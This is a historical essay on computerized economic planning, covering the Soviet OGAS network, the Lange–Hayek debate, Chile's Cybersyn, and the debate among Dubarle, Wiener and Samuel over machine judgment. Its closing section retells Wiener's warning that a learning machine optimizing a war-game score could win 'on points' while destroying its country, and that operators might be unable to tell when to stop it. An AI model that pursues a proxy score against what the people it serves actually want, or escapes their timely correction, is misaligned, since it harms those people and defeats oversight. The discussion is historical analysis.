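Glushkov estimated that the whole system would cost 20 billion rubles over three five-year plans and return at least 100 billion after 15 years. He expected the first 5 billion to pay for itself within five years. Reynolds adds that the system would have needed about 300,000 operators and taken 30 years to roll out. Glushkov told Kosygin that the project was more complicated than the space and nuclear programs combined, which was honest and probably true but can't have helped him win support.

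### The economists' alternative

Glushkov drew up an early draft of the network with Nikolai Fedorenko, who headed the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, and they published articles together in 1964. They later disagreed. Glushkov wanted the network to collect detailed information and help the center direct production. The mathematical economists around Fedorenko, building on Kantorovich's work, wanted the center to calculate prices and let factories use them to make more of their own decisions.

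The two-product plan shows how this would work. When a unit of steel and a machine hour each cost 1, the inputs for a unit of the first product cost 3 and those for a unit of the second cost 2. Each product is worth as much as its inputs, so both are worth making. Suppose an engineer then suggests a third product that is worth 4 but takes three units of steel and two machine hours. Its inputs cost 5, so the manager can reject it without asking Moscow.

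Prices also discourage hoarding. If steel costs 1 per unit, a factory that hoards 10 units spends 10 on steel it isn't using, so a manager whose bonus depends on profit has a reason not to hoard. When the center hands out steel for free and checks only output, hoarding costs the factory almost nothing.

But the center would have to send some quantities as well as prices, because both products exactly break even in the example and the manager has no reason to choose 20 and 60 over any other mix. The center would also have to get the prices right. If it calculated them from factory reports, it would face the same false figures as Glushkov's planners.

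A third group, which included the economist Yevsei Liberman, wanted to judge enterprises more by profit and less by detailed targets, without a national computer system. According to e-flux's *The Great Accelerator*, Liberman said this reform would cost no more than the paper it was printed on. In 1965 the government chose a reform along these lines, and Glushkov's 20 billion rubles looked expensive beside it. The reform disappointed its supporters. *Technology and Decision Making* (1980), an article in Slavic Review, described OGAS as the reform's technological alternative and successor.

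### Lange and Hayek

Western economists had been arguing since the 1920s about whether central planning could work. Ludwig von Mises had claimed that planners without real markets for machines and materials could not compare costs sensibly. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find suitable prices by trial and error. It would announce prices, then raise them for goods that ran short and lower them for goods in surplus. Managers would treat the prices as given, much as firms in a competitive market do.

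In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange went further and wrote that a computer could now solve the equations directly. He compared the market to a pre-electronic computing device. He accepted that some problems might be too large for any computer, but he thought mathematical programming could guide long-term investment better than markets, whose prices reflect present conditions.

Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist, thought this missed the main difficulty. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that nobody has all the facts a planner would need. They are scattered among people who each know something about their own circumstances, such as that a ship is about to sail half empty or that a machine stands idle on certain days. Much of this knowledge is out of date by the time anyone could report it, and some of it is skill that people can't put into words.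 Prices let people act on what they know without reporting it to a planner. If a mine closes and tin becomes more expensive, buyers use less of it without needing to know about the mine.

Lange's argument is about solving the linear program for x and y, while Hayek's is about where the other numbers come from. A foreman may know that a press can handle thinner steel if the operator slows it down. The planner's table lists "2 units of steel" because nobody has asked the foreman, who may not think of it until steel runs short. The hidden steel is a different problem because the manager could report it and chooses not to. Honest managers would solve that problem, but the planner would still lack the foreman's knowledge.

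But Hayek's argument does not show that all planning fails. Large companies in market economies plan a great deal internally, and many use linear programming to do it. They can do this partly because they are smaller than a country and partly because they can take most of their prices from the market, whereas Soviet planners would have had to calculate nearly all of theirs.

### How the plan stalled

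Glushkov's commission made the first cuts before the government considered the project, removing the project's economic part and keeping only the network. Glushkov recalled that the removed pages were secret and that somebody burned them, leaving his institute without a copy.

The Central Statistical Administration, which collected the country's economic figures, opposed Glushkov from the beginning. Its head, Vladimir Starovsky, argued that Lenin had started the agency and that it was coping well with its tasks. In November 1964 the government gave the agency the project to rework. For two years its staff counted documents in two remote places, Arkhangelsk and Nukus. From the number of reports, they calculated that computers there would need to perform 2,000 operations per second, a figure Glushkov thought ridiculous. The agency had measured the existing paperwork and left out planning altogether.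 A review commission rejected the result.

The project then went to Gosplan, which, according to Glushkov, had achieved nothing by 1968. Gosplan proposed that each ministry build its own system and that these somehow be merged later. This relieved Gosplan of responsibility and suited the ministries, which could now buy computers without sharing their figures.

Competition for money also kept civilians from using the best equipment. According to Baltic Worlds, economists asked the Defense Ministry in the mid-1960s to let civilians use the network it was building. The ministry replied that it got as much money for technology as it asked for, while the economists got nothing, and that if the two cooperated, neither would get any.

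Soviet leaders revived OGAS after learning in the late 1960s that the Americans were building ARPANET, a network that linked research computers. They set up another commission, despite Glushkov's plea not to, and it recommended a powerful new state committee to run the reform. On October 1, 1970, Glushkov presented the proposal to the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, in Stalin's former office. General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev and Kosygin, by then premier, were both away.

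The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, led the opposition. As Glushkov told it, Garbuzov described a poultry farm where a computer turned on music when a hen laid an egg and switched the lights on and off. He suggested that the country automate its poultry farms first and worry about a national system later. Glushkov heard two years afterward that Garbuzov had also raised a more serious objection with Kosygin, warning that the new committee would let the Party's Central Committee check up on the premier's economic decisions.

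The Politburo refused to fund the full system and adopted a weaker counterproposal. Accounts differ on what remained of the plan. Glushkov remembered a network of computing centers without the economic models, while Reynolds writes that ministries could install computers but not link them. Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation* quotes the historian Benjamin Peters, who judged the project "neither fully rejected nor approved". Glushkov warned the Politburo that economic trouble in the second half of the 1970s would force it to return to the question.

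### Computers without a network

Soviet agencies bought many computers in the 1970s, and some of them were useful. Glushkov's institute had already built a control system for a television factory in Lvov. The factory's director, Stepan Petrovsky, had asked for it and promised his full support, and a team of 15 had it running in about two years. Gilbey (2016), in a review of *How Not to Network a Nation*, notes some immediate gains from linear programming in local centers and industries.

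Connecting these systems was much harder. Glushkov's institute designed a standard system for factories, and the government ordered 600 copies for nine defense ministries. Only one ministry adopted the standard on any scale, because others had their own systems and wanted to keep them. Gerovitch describes the ministries as fiefdoms that built incompatible systems to protect their power.

The computers also produced a great deal of paper. Gerovitch reports that about 4 billion documents a year circulated in the Soviet economy in the early 1970s, and about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. A 200-fold increase is so large that the two counts may not have covered the same things. He also reports that a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures for approval to make an ordinary flat iron.

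Kitova and Kitov argue in *History of the Automated Systems for Managing the National Economy* that the Red Book and OGAS projects succeeded through their influence on Russia's later digital economy. The engineers and methods that came out of the projects may well have had that influence, but it does not support the original case that computers would make central planning work.

### Why there was no network

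Slava Gerovitch and Benjamin Peters both blame Soviet institutions, but in different ways. In *InterNyet*, Gerovitch (2008) treats the network as a political proposal in technical form. The reformers needed approval from the agencies whose power they wanted to reduce, and the agencies kept the computers but removed the reform. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) quotes Gerovitch as writing that the reformers wanted to change the government with a tool "whose uses the government itself defined."

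In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters (2016) puts more weight on rivalry. Soviet ministries competed for money and influence with few rules to restrain them, although the state looked like a strict hierarchy. American agencies, universities and companies, by contrast, cooperated on ARPANET with government money. The Defense Ministry's reply to the economists fits Peters's explanation especially well, because the ministry was protecting its budget and faced no threat from reform. Starovsky's resistance and the removal of the economic models fit Gerovitch's better. The two accounts agree on most points, but they are not independent, because Peters built on Gerovitch's research.

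The main technical explanation is that the Soviet Union had too few computers, and the ones it had were slow. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) cites a census of January 1970 that found 5,500 in operation, against 62,500 in the United States. If each of Glushkov's 20,000 local sites had needed its own computer, the network would have required nearly four times as many as the country had. Sharing distant computers through terminals would have reduced this number but required good telephone lines. The first "network" at Fedorenko's institute had two computers, which its staff linked because one was too weak for their simulations.

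Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, replies that technological backwardness can't be the explanation, because the Soviet military had working networks. This is good evidence that Soviet engineers could connect computers, but weaker evidence that they could have calculated the plan. The standard way to solve n simultaneous equations takes about n³/3 multiplications. At a million multiplications per second, roughly the speed of the best Soviet computer of the late 1960s, 1,000 equations take about six minutes and a million take more than 10,000 years. Planners could have saved most of this time by grouping similar products and by using the fact that each product needs only a few inputs. But grouping loses details such as which size of bolt a factory needs, and shortages often occurred at that level of detail.

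The order of events favors the institutional explanations of why nobody built OGAS. Officials cut the economic models in the early 1960s and passed the project between agencies for years, long before anyone tried the task on a computer. Ministries that had working computers declined to connect them. If slow machines had been the main obstacle, one would expect a trial in one region, followed by complaints about speed. The absence of Brezhnev and Kosygin in 1970 probably mattered less than it seems, because the project would still have needed the same ministries to hand over their data.

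The institutional evidence is little help in judging whether OGAS would have worked. The distorted reports and piles of documents of the 1970s came from the disconnected systems that Glushkov had opposed, so they do not clearly support Hayek. Glushkov could have argued that his network would let planners see a factory's figures before a ministry altered them. The Lvov factory is some evidence that good data was possible when a director wanted the system and could check the data by walking across the floor. Even with the network, a planner in Moscow could not have checked in person whether a factory that reported 90 units of steel actually had 100, and the factory would still have had a reason to underreport.

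## The case for alerting people and Chile's Cybersyn

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, believed that governments collected far more information than they could use and got it too late. He wanted a computer to read each factory's figures every day, discard those that showed nothing unusual and raise an alarm about the rest. The people closest to the problem would decide what to do. Glushkov's OGAS would have let planners in Moscow look up any factory's figures, whereas Beer wanted officials in the capital to see hardly any of them.

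Chile gave him the chance to try this. Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in November 1970 and set out to nationalize major industries by legal means. By the end of 1971, his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. In *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, the historian Eden Medina (2006) writes that fewer than a quarter of the firms the government expropriated in the first year had been on its list for nationalization. Workers sometimes seized factories against Allende's wishes. The government replaced the old managers with appointees called interventors and divided the posts equally among the parties in its coalition, whether or not a party had enough qualified people. Production statistics took about six months to arrive.

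In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, CORFO, asked Beer for advice. Flores had read Beer's books after working as a student for Beer's consulting firm. Beer flew to Santiago that November and drew up a plan within ten days. The team later named the system Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy."

### Units within units

Beer relied on the law of requisite variety, a rule from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Variety is the number of states a system can be in, and the law holds that a controller's variety must match that of the system it controls. A ministry cannot match everything that might happen in hundreds of factories, so Beer's solution was to let the factories deal with most of it themselves.

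Suppose 400 firms each send in ten figures a day. Nobody can study 4,000 figures every day. If the computer flags 1 in 100 as unusual, it sends 40 alarms to the firms. If the firms fix 30 of these problems in time, the other 10 go up to the committees that supervise each industry. If the committees settle 8, the national managers have 2 left to discuss.

Beer modeled this arrangement on the human nervous system. A runner's heart speeds up without any conscious decision, and the runner may think about it only when something hurts. Beer argued that every organization able to survive in a changing environment, which he called a viable system, has five functions. In a textile company they would be:

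- System 1: the plants that make the cloth.
- System 2: the channels that carry information between the plants and up to their managers.
- System 3: the managers who run daily operations.
- System 4: the people who study the outside world and plan ahead.
- System 5: the chief executive, who sets the overall direction.

Each plant is also a viable system with the same five functions, and so is each department inside it. The company, in turn, is one unit of an industry, and the industry is one unit of the national economy. Beer called this nesting "recursion." It let his team use one model and one computer program at every level.

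An alarm goes first to the unit where the trouble is. If the unit's figures don't return to normal within a set time, the alarm goes to the next level up. Beer called it an algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Like pain, it shows that something is wrong but not what.

The recovery time determines how centralized the system is, from zero, where the ministry learns of every problem at once, to unlimited, where it never learns of any. Beer called choosing these periods "designing freedom."

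On November 12, 1971, Beer explained the model to Allende, who had trained as a pathologist and followed the biology easily. Beer writes in *Brain of the Firm* that he had reserved System 5 for the president, but that when he drew that box, Allende leaned back and said, "at last, el pueblo" (the people). Allende wanted the system to be decentralizing, anti-bureaucratic and open to workers' participation, and he told Beer to go ahead.

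### Four days at a plant

The team measured each activity with three numbers. Suppose a mill makes 80 tons of cloth a day, could make 100 with its present equipment, and could make 125 if someone removed its bottlenecks. Beer called these its actual output, capability and potentiality. The mill's productivity is 80/100, or 80 percent. Its latency, the share of its potential that it is equipped to reach, is 100/125, also 80 percent. Multiplying the two gives an overall performance of 64 percent. The team also tracked absenteeism as a rough measure of unrest.

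The harder task was to tell when a change in such a figure mattered. For example, a plant's output index might normally stay close to 100 but read 99, 103, 88 and 87 on four successive days. The average is about 94, which hides the drop. An alarm set to go off below 90 would catch the drop on the third day, but it would also go off whenever the plant lost a few hours' work to one late delivery.

Cyberstride, the project's statistical software, used a method that P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens had published in December 1971. Beer read their paper overnight and dropped the technique his team had just agreed on. The new method calculates the probability of each of several explanations and revises it as new figures arrive.

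A simplified version has three possible explanations for a reading: ordinary variation, a disturbance that lasts one day, and a lasting change in the plant's level of output. Suppose ordinary readings have a standard deviation of 4, and either of the other two explanations adds a shock with a standard deviation of 12. Before the third reading, ordinary variation has a probability of 90 percent and the other two have 5 percent each. By Bayes's rule, each explanation's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the likelihood of the new reading under that explanation.

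A reading of 88 is about 18 times as likely with a disturbance as without one. Ordinary variation started out 18 times as probable as either alternative, so all three explanations are now about equally probable, and it takes the fourth reading to show which is correct.

| Explanation | Before the third reading | After 88 | After 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variation | 90% | 33% | under 1% |
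| One-day disturbance | 5% | 33% | under 1% |
| Lasting change | 5% | 33% | over 98% |

A reading of 87 would be very surprising if the trouble had lasted only one day, because output should then have returned to about 100, but it is close to what would be expected if the level had fallen for good. (The last column ignores the small chance of a second, unrelated disturbance.) If the fourth reading had been 101, the probability of a lasting change would have dropped to about 4 percent. The full program also looked for gradual trends and became more sensitive after a surprising figure.

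The program cannot distinguish a broken loom from a lack of cotton, but somebody at the plant probably can. Hayek's argument about local knowledge therefore supports sending the alarm to the plant first, at least when the plant can fix the problem itself.

The method also works when a plant understates its capacity. Suppose a plant that can make 100 units claims it can make only 90. If it makes 85, its productivity appears to be 94 percent instead of 85 percent. But if output then falls by a tenth, the index also falls by a tenth, so the program can still detect the change. To hide the drop, the manager would have to falsify the daily figures. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2022), in *Project Cybersyn*, notes that Medina's book on the project does not discuss this danger, and suggests that it would have mattered if Cybersyn had become important.

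### What the team finished

The telex network, called Cybernet, was the only part of Cybersyn the government used regularly. Chile's national computer center could give the project time on just one mainframe, so the team needed a cheap way to get figures to it from across the country. In an article also called *Project Cybersyn*, Medina writes that the team found 400 telex machines that the previous government had bought and never installed. Each firm could send data only once a day, although Beer wrote of controlling the economy in real time. The staff had to keep reminding managers to send the data, and team members sometimes won a manager's support by promising a free telex.

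Cyberstride worked, but slowly. The London office of the consulting firm Arthur Andersen wrote a temporary version, which produced its first printout on March 21, 1972. In May it needed a week to process eight series of figures because computer time was scarce. Delays on the first mainframe exceeded 48 hours, and the team moved the work to a less busy one. By July the program was handling thirty indices routinely. The permanent version produced its first printout in November.

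Beer and the Chilean government gave very different figures for how many firms took part. Beer wrote that the system covered about 400 enterprises and 70 percent of the "socio-industrial economy" around October 1972. In May 1973 Allende told Congress that it included 26.7 percent of nationalized firms, which earned half of the sector's revenue. Beer may have counted every firm that had a telex connection. Even Allende's figure included firms that had only partly joined.

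The economic simulator, CHECO, never got past the experimental stage. Beer wanted ministers to test policies on it before adopting them. He rejected the input-output tables that planners normally used, because they assumed a fixed economic structure and Chile was trying to change its own. Ron Anderton, an engineer in London, built the model with software developed by Jay Forrester, who had earlier helped plan SAGE. When early tests with national statistics failed, the team blamed the delay in the data. Shalizi points out that Medina never mentions a decision-maker consulting the model.

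A prototype of the operations room was finished in late December 1972, and *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2012) describes it in detail. Seven fiberglass chairs stood in a hexagonal room lined with screens, and people changed the display by pressing buttons on the armrests. Beer wanted large buttons because he assumed the men in the chairs could not type, and he hoped workers' committees would use the room too. But the screens showed slides, and designers had to draw every chart by hand. Allende visited on December 30 and pressed a button, but the room never went into regular operation.

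### The truckers' strike

In October 1972 small-scale truckers in the remote southern province of Aisén went on strike, and the protest soon spread across Chile. According to an article in the collection *Chile: the balanced view*, Allende's supporters called it an employers' lockout, while his opponents called it a national strike. About 40,000 truck owners stopped delivering food, fuel and raw materials, and some blocked roads. Shopkeepers and professional associations joined in. The American government gave the strikers substantial financial support.

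Flores set up a command center in the presidential palace and connected it by telex to others for areas such as transportation, energy and food supply. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day, and he called the noise of 20 machines in the industrial center "indescribable." Officials used the messages to find out which roads were open, where fuel was short and where the government's trucks were. Gustavo Silva, an energy official at CORFO, credited the network with coordinating 200 trucks whose drivers had stayed loyal.

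Medina found that both team members and outsiders who used the network agreed that it helped the government survive. Their agreement is good evidence that officials relied on the messages, but weaker evidence that the network affected the outcome, because many of the witnesses belonged to the government and nobody could observe the same strike without the telex. A letter by team member Herman Schwember, dated November 6, 1972, is useful because he wrote it that week. But he was writing about how much "influence and power" the team had gained, and he could have been right about that even if the deliveries had gone badly.

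The strike ended on November 2 with a political compromise in which Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet. Shalizi thinks the network probably bought the government time and a stronger bargaining position. He adds that telegrams would have worked as well, and that the coordination seems not to have used Cyberstride.

The strike was therefore a poor test of Beer's main idea. Officials read the messages themselves and sent orders out from the center, whereas Beer had wanted local people to act first. His model allowed central control when a problem was too big for one plant, and sharing out a few hundred trucks was. But after the strike the government expanded the telex network and not Cyberstride, and Beer concluded that with instant communication "the filtration system can be relatively crude." This was a large concession, because he had argued that officials needed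 a computer to filter their information.

### Output in twenty sectors

Production figures offer a check on the participants' memories. In *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, the economist Sebastian Edwards (2026) studied monthly data for twenty sectors and found that the strike cut total industrial output by about 9 percent. He also examined whether the four sectors the government had designated as priorities did better than they would have without help.

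He could not simply compare them with the other sixteen, because some industries need trucks more than others. So he used an economic model to predict how far each sector's output would fall. Models of this type combine two assumptions about production. In the Leontief part, producers need inputs in fixed proportions, so a cannery without cans stops however much fruit it has. In the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) part, producers can replace one input with another to some degree, as when a factory burns coal because it has no oil.

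The priority sectors beat their predictions by 17 index points on average. Edwards used a permutation test to see how unusual the gap between priority and other sectors was. The test repeatedly assigns the priority label to four of the twenty sectors at random, from 4,845 possible combinations, and calculates the gap each time. The real gap was at the 90th percentile, so about one random choice in ten would produce a gap at least as large (p = 0.100).

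This is weak evidence that priority sectors did better. It misses the usual standard of p = 0.05, but with only four priority sectors and one strike, a real effect could easily do so. The result also depends on the model. If the model exaggerates how badly a strike hurts industries with simple supply chains, those industries will do better than predicted even without any help.

Even if the gap is real, the design cannot show that the telex caused it. The gains were concentrated in sectors with state-owned firms, simple supply chains and military help with distribution, any of which could have raised output on its own. If army trucks brought coal to a state steel mill that was running short, the mill would do better than predicted whether the dispatcher learned of the shortage by telex, telephone or army radio. Separating these causes would require comparing plants with the same priority and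 military support, only some of which had a telex, and four sectors are too few for that.

In food and beverages, where Edwards thinks coordination mattered most, priority status brought no measurable protection. This is not very surprising, because food comes from many farms and goes to many shops, and a message about a shortage is of little use without a truck to send. Edwards calls his overall result "a partial vindication" of Cybersyn, but his evidence better supports the claim that the government's emergency effort as a whole helped some industries than the claim that the network did.

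### Medina and the critics

Medina argues that Cybersyn helped keep the government running even though it was unfinished. After the strike, CORFO combined telex reports from around the country into a daily summary for the palace, with charts of production, transportation and trouble spots. The figures were several days old, a great improvement on the earlier delay of six months. She also sees the project as an example of politics shaping technology. Allende and Beer faced much the same problem, since Allende wanted socialism without giving up individual freedoms and Beer wanted to keep an organization stable while its parts stayed autonomous.

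Shalizi worked largely from Medina's book and accepts most of her facts, but he thinks only the telex was useful. In his view, Cyberstride's results came too late to prevent trouble, and even with a prompt alarm, managers would still have had to find another supplier themselves. He compares the completed system to a modern dashboard that tracks performance figures and flags sudden changes, and he rejects the idea that it could have replaced markets.

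The processing times support him on Cyberstride, because a manager would already know that the warehouse was empty last week. At least one factory did use the project's measurements, though. Raimundo Beca, the interventor at the appliance maker MADEMSA, said that employees used the figures to set bonuses and encourage collective production. But Beca also directed the national computer center, and MADEMSA stopped work on Cybersyn when he left.

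The telex network was also an achievement of the project, although it did not depend on cybernetics. KoozArch's *How to Manage a National Economy* points out that the team had to decide where to put each machine to create the channels the government would need in a crisis. Another agency could have installed the stored machines, but none had.

A harsher criticism is that Cybersyn was mostly image. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* calls it "a masterful branding effort" and describes a small, ambitious faction that used the labor unrest of 1971 to strengthen its position in the government. Some evidence supports this. Beer urged the government to feature Cybersyn in its propaganda and had a well-known folk singer write a song about it. Flores hoped that "a certain myth" about his scientific qualifications would win him support, and the project had some of the country's best designers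 work on a room full of hand-drawn slides.

But the team publicized Cybersyn poorly, which suggests that publicity was not its main purpose. Allende never gave the inaugural speech Beer had drafted for him, and most workers did not know the system existed. Photographs of the room made Cybersyn famous later, so the charge fits its present reputation better than the work of 1972.

### "Chile Run by Computer"

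On January 7, 1973, the British newspaper the Observer introduced Cybersyn to its readers as a secret system for controlling an entire economy, under the headline "Chile Run by Computer." The Chilean magazine Qué Pasa warned that the government was controlling people by computer, and two British science magazines published complaints that the design was too centralized. Herb Grosch, an American computer expert who had advised Chile's previous government, called the idea "beastly" and doubted that anyone could have built it in a few months.

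The headline was false, since the computer only checked figures for changes and people made all the decisions. The complaint about centralization is harder to dismiss, because Allende had said that his government would always favor a centralized economy and that companies would have to conform to its planning.

Beer replied that centralizing the economy had never been the intention. Ideally each factory would have had its own small computer, but Chile could not afford them, so the factories shared a machine in Santiago. Plants would receive the first alarm and could add their own indices without revealing what these measured. After the strike he insisted that workers should control the system and build the models of their factories, because they knew the plants best.

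The team did not follow this design. Isaquino Benadof, who managed the computing, recalled that his office sent its results to CORFO's telex room without notifying the interventors. In Medina's book, as Shalizi quotes it, the staff alerted the firm, the telex room and the project director at the same time. In both versions, the firm lost its chance to solve the problem before its superiors heard about it. Engineers also often ignored the workers and dealt directly with managers. Tomás Kohn, who modeled textile factories for the project, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that the revolution in management was "not accepted, nor even understood." He feared it might end in more bureaucracy.

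Beer's protection for the plants depended on officials in Santiago choosing not to look at data they already had. Government engineers also set the recovery times, and a less tolerant government could have reduced them to zero without buying new equipment. Beer warned that the system's pieces "could become instruments of oppression" if people took it apart and used them in other ways. In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build something similar.

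Rod Thomas, of Newcastle Business School, applied a test from political philosophy to Allende's leadership and concluded that it was not hostile to freedom or democracy. That is a reasonable defense of the people who commissioned Cybersyn, but it does not answer the objection that the design would have protected a plant's autonomy only as long as such people stayed in charge.

### September 1973

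On September 8, 1973, Allende asked the team to move the operations room to the presidential palace. The armed forces overthrew his government three days later, and he died during the coup. Officers questioned members of the team about the system, and one soldier stabbed the room's slides with a knife. The military then dismantled the room. It later privatized most of the nationalized firms, so it had no use for a system to manage them.

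Medina argues that politics can end a technology whatever its merits, and the coup is a clear example. The coup prevented anyone from finding out whether Cybersyn could have worked, but it does not show that the system was failing. With faster processing, Cyberstride might have given useful warnings, but nobody can know whether plants would have solved their problems in the time allowed or whether officials would have learned to wait. The training courses for workers had barely begun, so the low participation in 1972 is not a fair measure of what Beer wanted.

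Some of Cybersyn's limits were already clear, however. In *Runaway Inflation in Chile, 1970-1973* (2024), Sebastian Edwards calculates that inflation exceeded an annualized 1,500 percent over six months. He blames strict price controls for severe economic imbalances, and argues that inflation, shortages and black markets turned much of the middle class against the government. Cybersyn measured production in nationalized firms and could do nothing about these problems. Flores, who became economics minister after the strike, came to the same conclusion. Beer instead wanted to extend cybernetics to distribution and consumption, and he had already proposed home meters that would let people signal pleasure or displeasure at political broadcasts.

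Beer's method works best when problems are rare and local people can fix them. In the example of 400 firms, only 2 of the 40 daily alarms reached the national managers. Suppose instead that a shortage of foreign currency leaves many plants without imported parts, and 1 figure in 10 is abnormal, which produces 400 alarms a day. Neither the plants nor the industry committees can fix the currency shortage, so nearly all 400 alarms go to the national managers when the recovery times run out.

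## The case against handing judgment to machines

Critics of automated judgment variously claimed that machines could not judge, that they judged badly, and that they should not judge even if they could do it well. A working machine would disprove the first claim but not the third. The claims were easy to confuse, and much of the debate between 1948 and 1976 went wrong because people answered a claim their opponents had not made.

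### Dubarle's governing machine

On December 28, 1948, the French newspaper Le Monde published a review of Wiener's *Cybernetics* by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar. Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique* notes that he had trained in mathematical logic. He took the engineering seriously and listed machines he thought people might soon build, including one to run a postal checking office and one to beat the average chess player. Then he imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing.

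The machine Dubarle described would gather information, on production and markets for example, and combine it with the average psychology of the population to calculate how a situation would probably develop. It would also take account of *mesures*, which Wiener translated as measurable quantities. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints the French text, in which the term more naturally means steps a government can take. On that reading, the machine would compare policies as well as forecast.

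Dubarle thought a governing machine was possible in theory. The anti-aircraft predictor already worked with probabilities, so uncertainty about people did not rule it out. Chess machines showed that a computer could choose a good move, and he thought governing resembled the games that the mathematician John von Neumann had studied, except with incomplete rules. The state would become the best-informed player in every game. It could, without violence, leave everyone else to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan.

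He did not expect such a machine soon. There was too much information to collect, and the forecasts would be unstable because people react to each result and change the rules of the game as they play it.

Suppose a city normally buys 100 tons of sugar a month, but the government mistakenly forecasts 110 and then uses each month's sales as its forecast for the next. Some people suspect a shortage and stock up. If they buy an extra half ton for every ton by which the forecast exceeds 100, sales are 105 in the first month and 102.5 in the second, and the error keeps shrinking. If they buy an extra ton and a half instead, sales reach 115, then 122.5, then almost 134, and each month's figures look like more evidence that demand is growing. A government that knew exactly how people would react could forecast 100 and be right, but in Dubarle's game the reactions keep changing too.

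The forecast would be stable if people did not react to it. Dubarle saw two ways this could happen. Most people could remain unaware of what was going on while better-informed players exploited them, or they could willingly leave decisions to a few leaders. He feared a world state that achieved "statistical happiness" for the masses through deliberate injustice.

Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, calls this a dystopia from the birth of computing. Dubarle was more ambivalent, since he also wrote that the machine might make up for the obvious inadequacy of existing politicians. But his argument about stability is strong, and it applies to the Soviet factory managers who hid steel because they knew how planners would use their reports.

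His real-life example was weaker. The Gallup poll had just wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat President Truman in the 1948 election. Gallup had stopped interviewing too early and missed a late shift toward Truman, so the failure shows that opinion can change quickly, not that voters were reacting to the forecast.

### Wiener's answer

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) quoted Dubarle at length and replied that the danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such machines to control everyone else. He did not find the machine itself frightening because he thought it was far too crude to take control of humanity.

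Wiener thought that leaders could govern, even without a machine, by methods as narrow and indifferent to human possibilities as mechanically designed ones. He wrote that both sides of the Cold War were already using a sort of governing machine, a mechanical technique that suited machine-like groups of policymakers. He had game theory particularly in mind. He also counted government bureaus, armies and corporations as machines if they used people as cogs.

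This makes his objection much broader but also harder to test, because almost any large office with written procedures could qualify as a machine. A rule that people must approve every decision would not have satisfied him, because on this view a clerk who stamps whatever the computer prints is part of the machine.

Wiener complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what," meaning the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He described an engineer who bought an expensive player piano because the mechanism fascinated him, though he had no particular interest in the music. The early history of SAGE closely fits this description, since its designers had a computer before they had a use for it.

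He then distinguished between decision-making machines that can learn and those that cannot. A machine that cannot learn follows its instructions literally, so people should examine the principles behind those instructions before relying on it. One that can learn may make decisions that its owners would not have made and would not accept. In either case, he thought, people who handed their responsibility to the machine would end up bearing it themselves.

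### Victory on points

By 1960 Wiener was more worried about the machines themselves. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he began by rejecting the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main evidence was a checkers program at IBM. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

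Programs of this kind score each possible move by adding up several factors, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose a program gives 3 points for winning a piece and 1 point for each square of extra mobility. A move that wins a piece but loses two squares of mobility scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the program chooses a quiet move that gains two squares and scores 2. From time to time, the program searches for the weights that best separate the games it won from those it lost. If this raises the value of a piece to 5, the capture scores 3 and the program chooses it instead. The programmer chose the factors and the method of adjusting the weights, but did not choose the new weights and may not foresee the moves they lead to.

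Wiener then argued that people can in principle work out why a fast machine did something, but perhaps not until long after it has finished. He compared this with locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the brain receives no signals about their position, so the patient cannot stand. Likewise, the operators of a fast machine may be able to switch it off but lack the information to know when they should.

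His most serious example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that someone would use a learning machine to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Humanity would not survive enough nuclear wars for the machine to learn from them, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might produce "a nominal victory on points" in a war that destroyed the country.

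Suppose a war game awards a point for each enemy target destroyed and deducts a point for each city the player loses. A plan that destroys 100 targets and loses 60 cities scores 40, while a plan that avoids the war scores 0. A machine that maximizes the score will choose the first plan, although hardly anybody in the country would want it. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had "better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want.

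### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in Science that September. He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. In his view, its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or lesser goals that the program derives from them by rules the programmer wrote. A program might change those rules, but only if someone had told it how. Samuel saw an unbridgeable gap between this and a machine that wanted something for itself. Anokhin took much the same position in Moscow two years later.

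Samuel kept to this view. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and thought that people should, in fairness, delegate some perplexing problems to machines. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he praised an earlier paper by Wiener as "level-headed" and contrasted it with the 1960 warning.

Samuel was right that his program had no will, but most of Wiener's argument does not depend on it having one. The machine in the war game does exactly what its instructions require. Samuel's point that programs only carry out people's instructions, or goals derived from them, is therefore closer to a premise of Wiener's warning than an answer to it.

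The two also meant different things by what people "put into" a machine. Samuel had put everything into his checkers program in the sense that every move followed from his instructions and the games it had played, but he could not predict its moves well enough to beat it. The Bomarc missile's much simpler equipment also produced a result nobody intended while working as designed. When two telephone lines went dead, the receiver amplified the signal just as its designers had arranged, and a missile rose into firing position.

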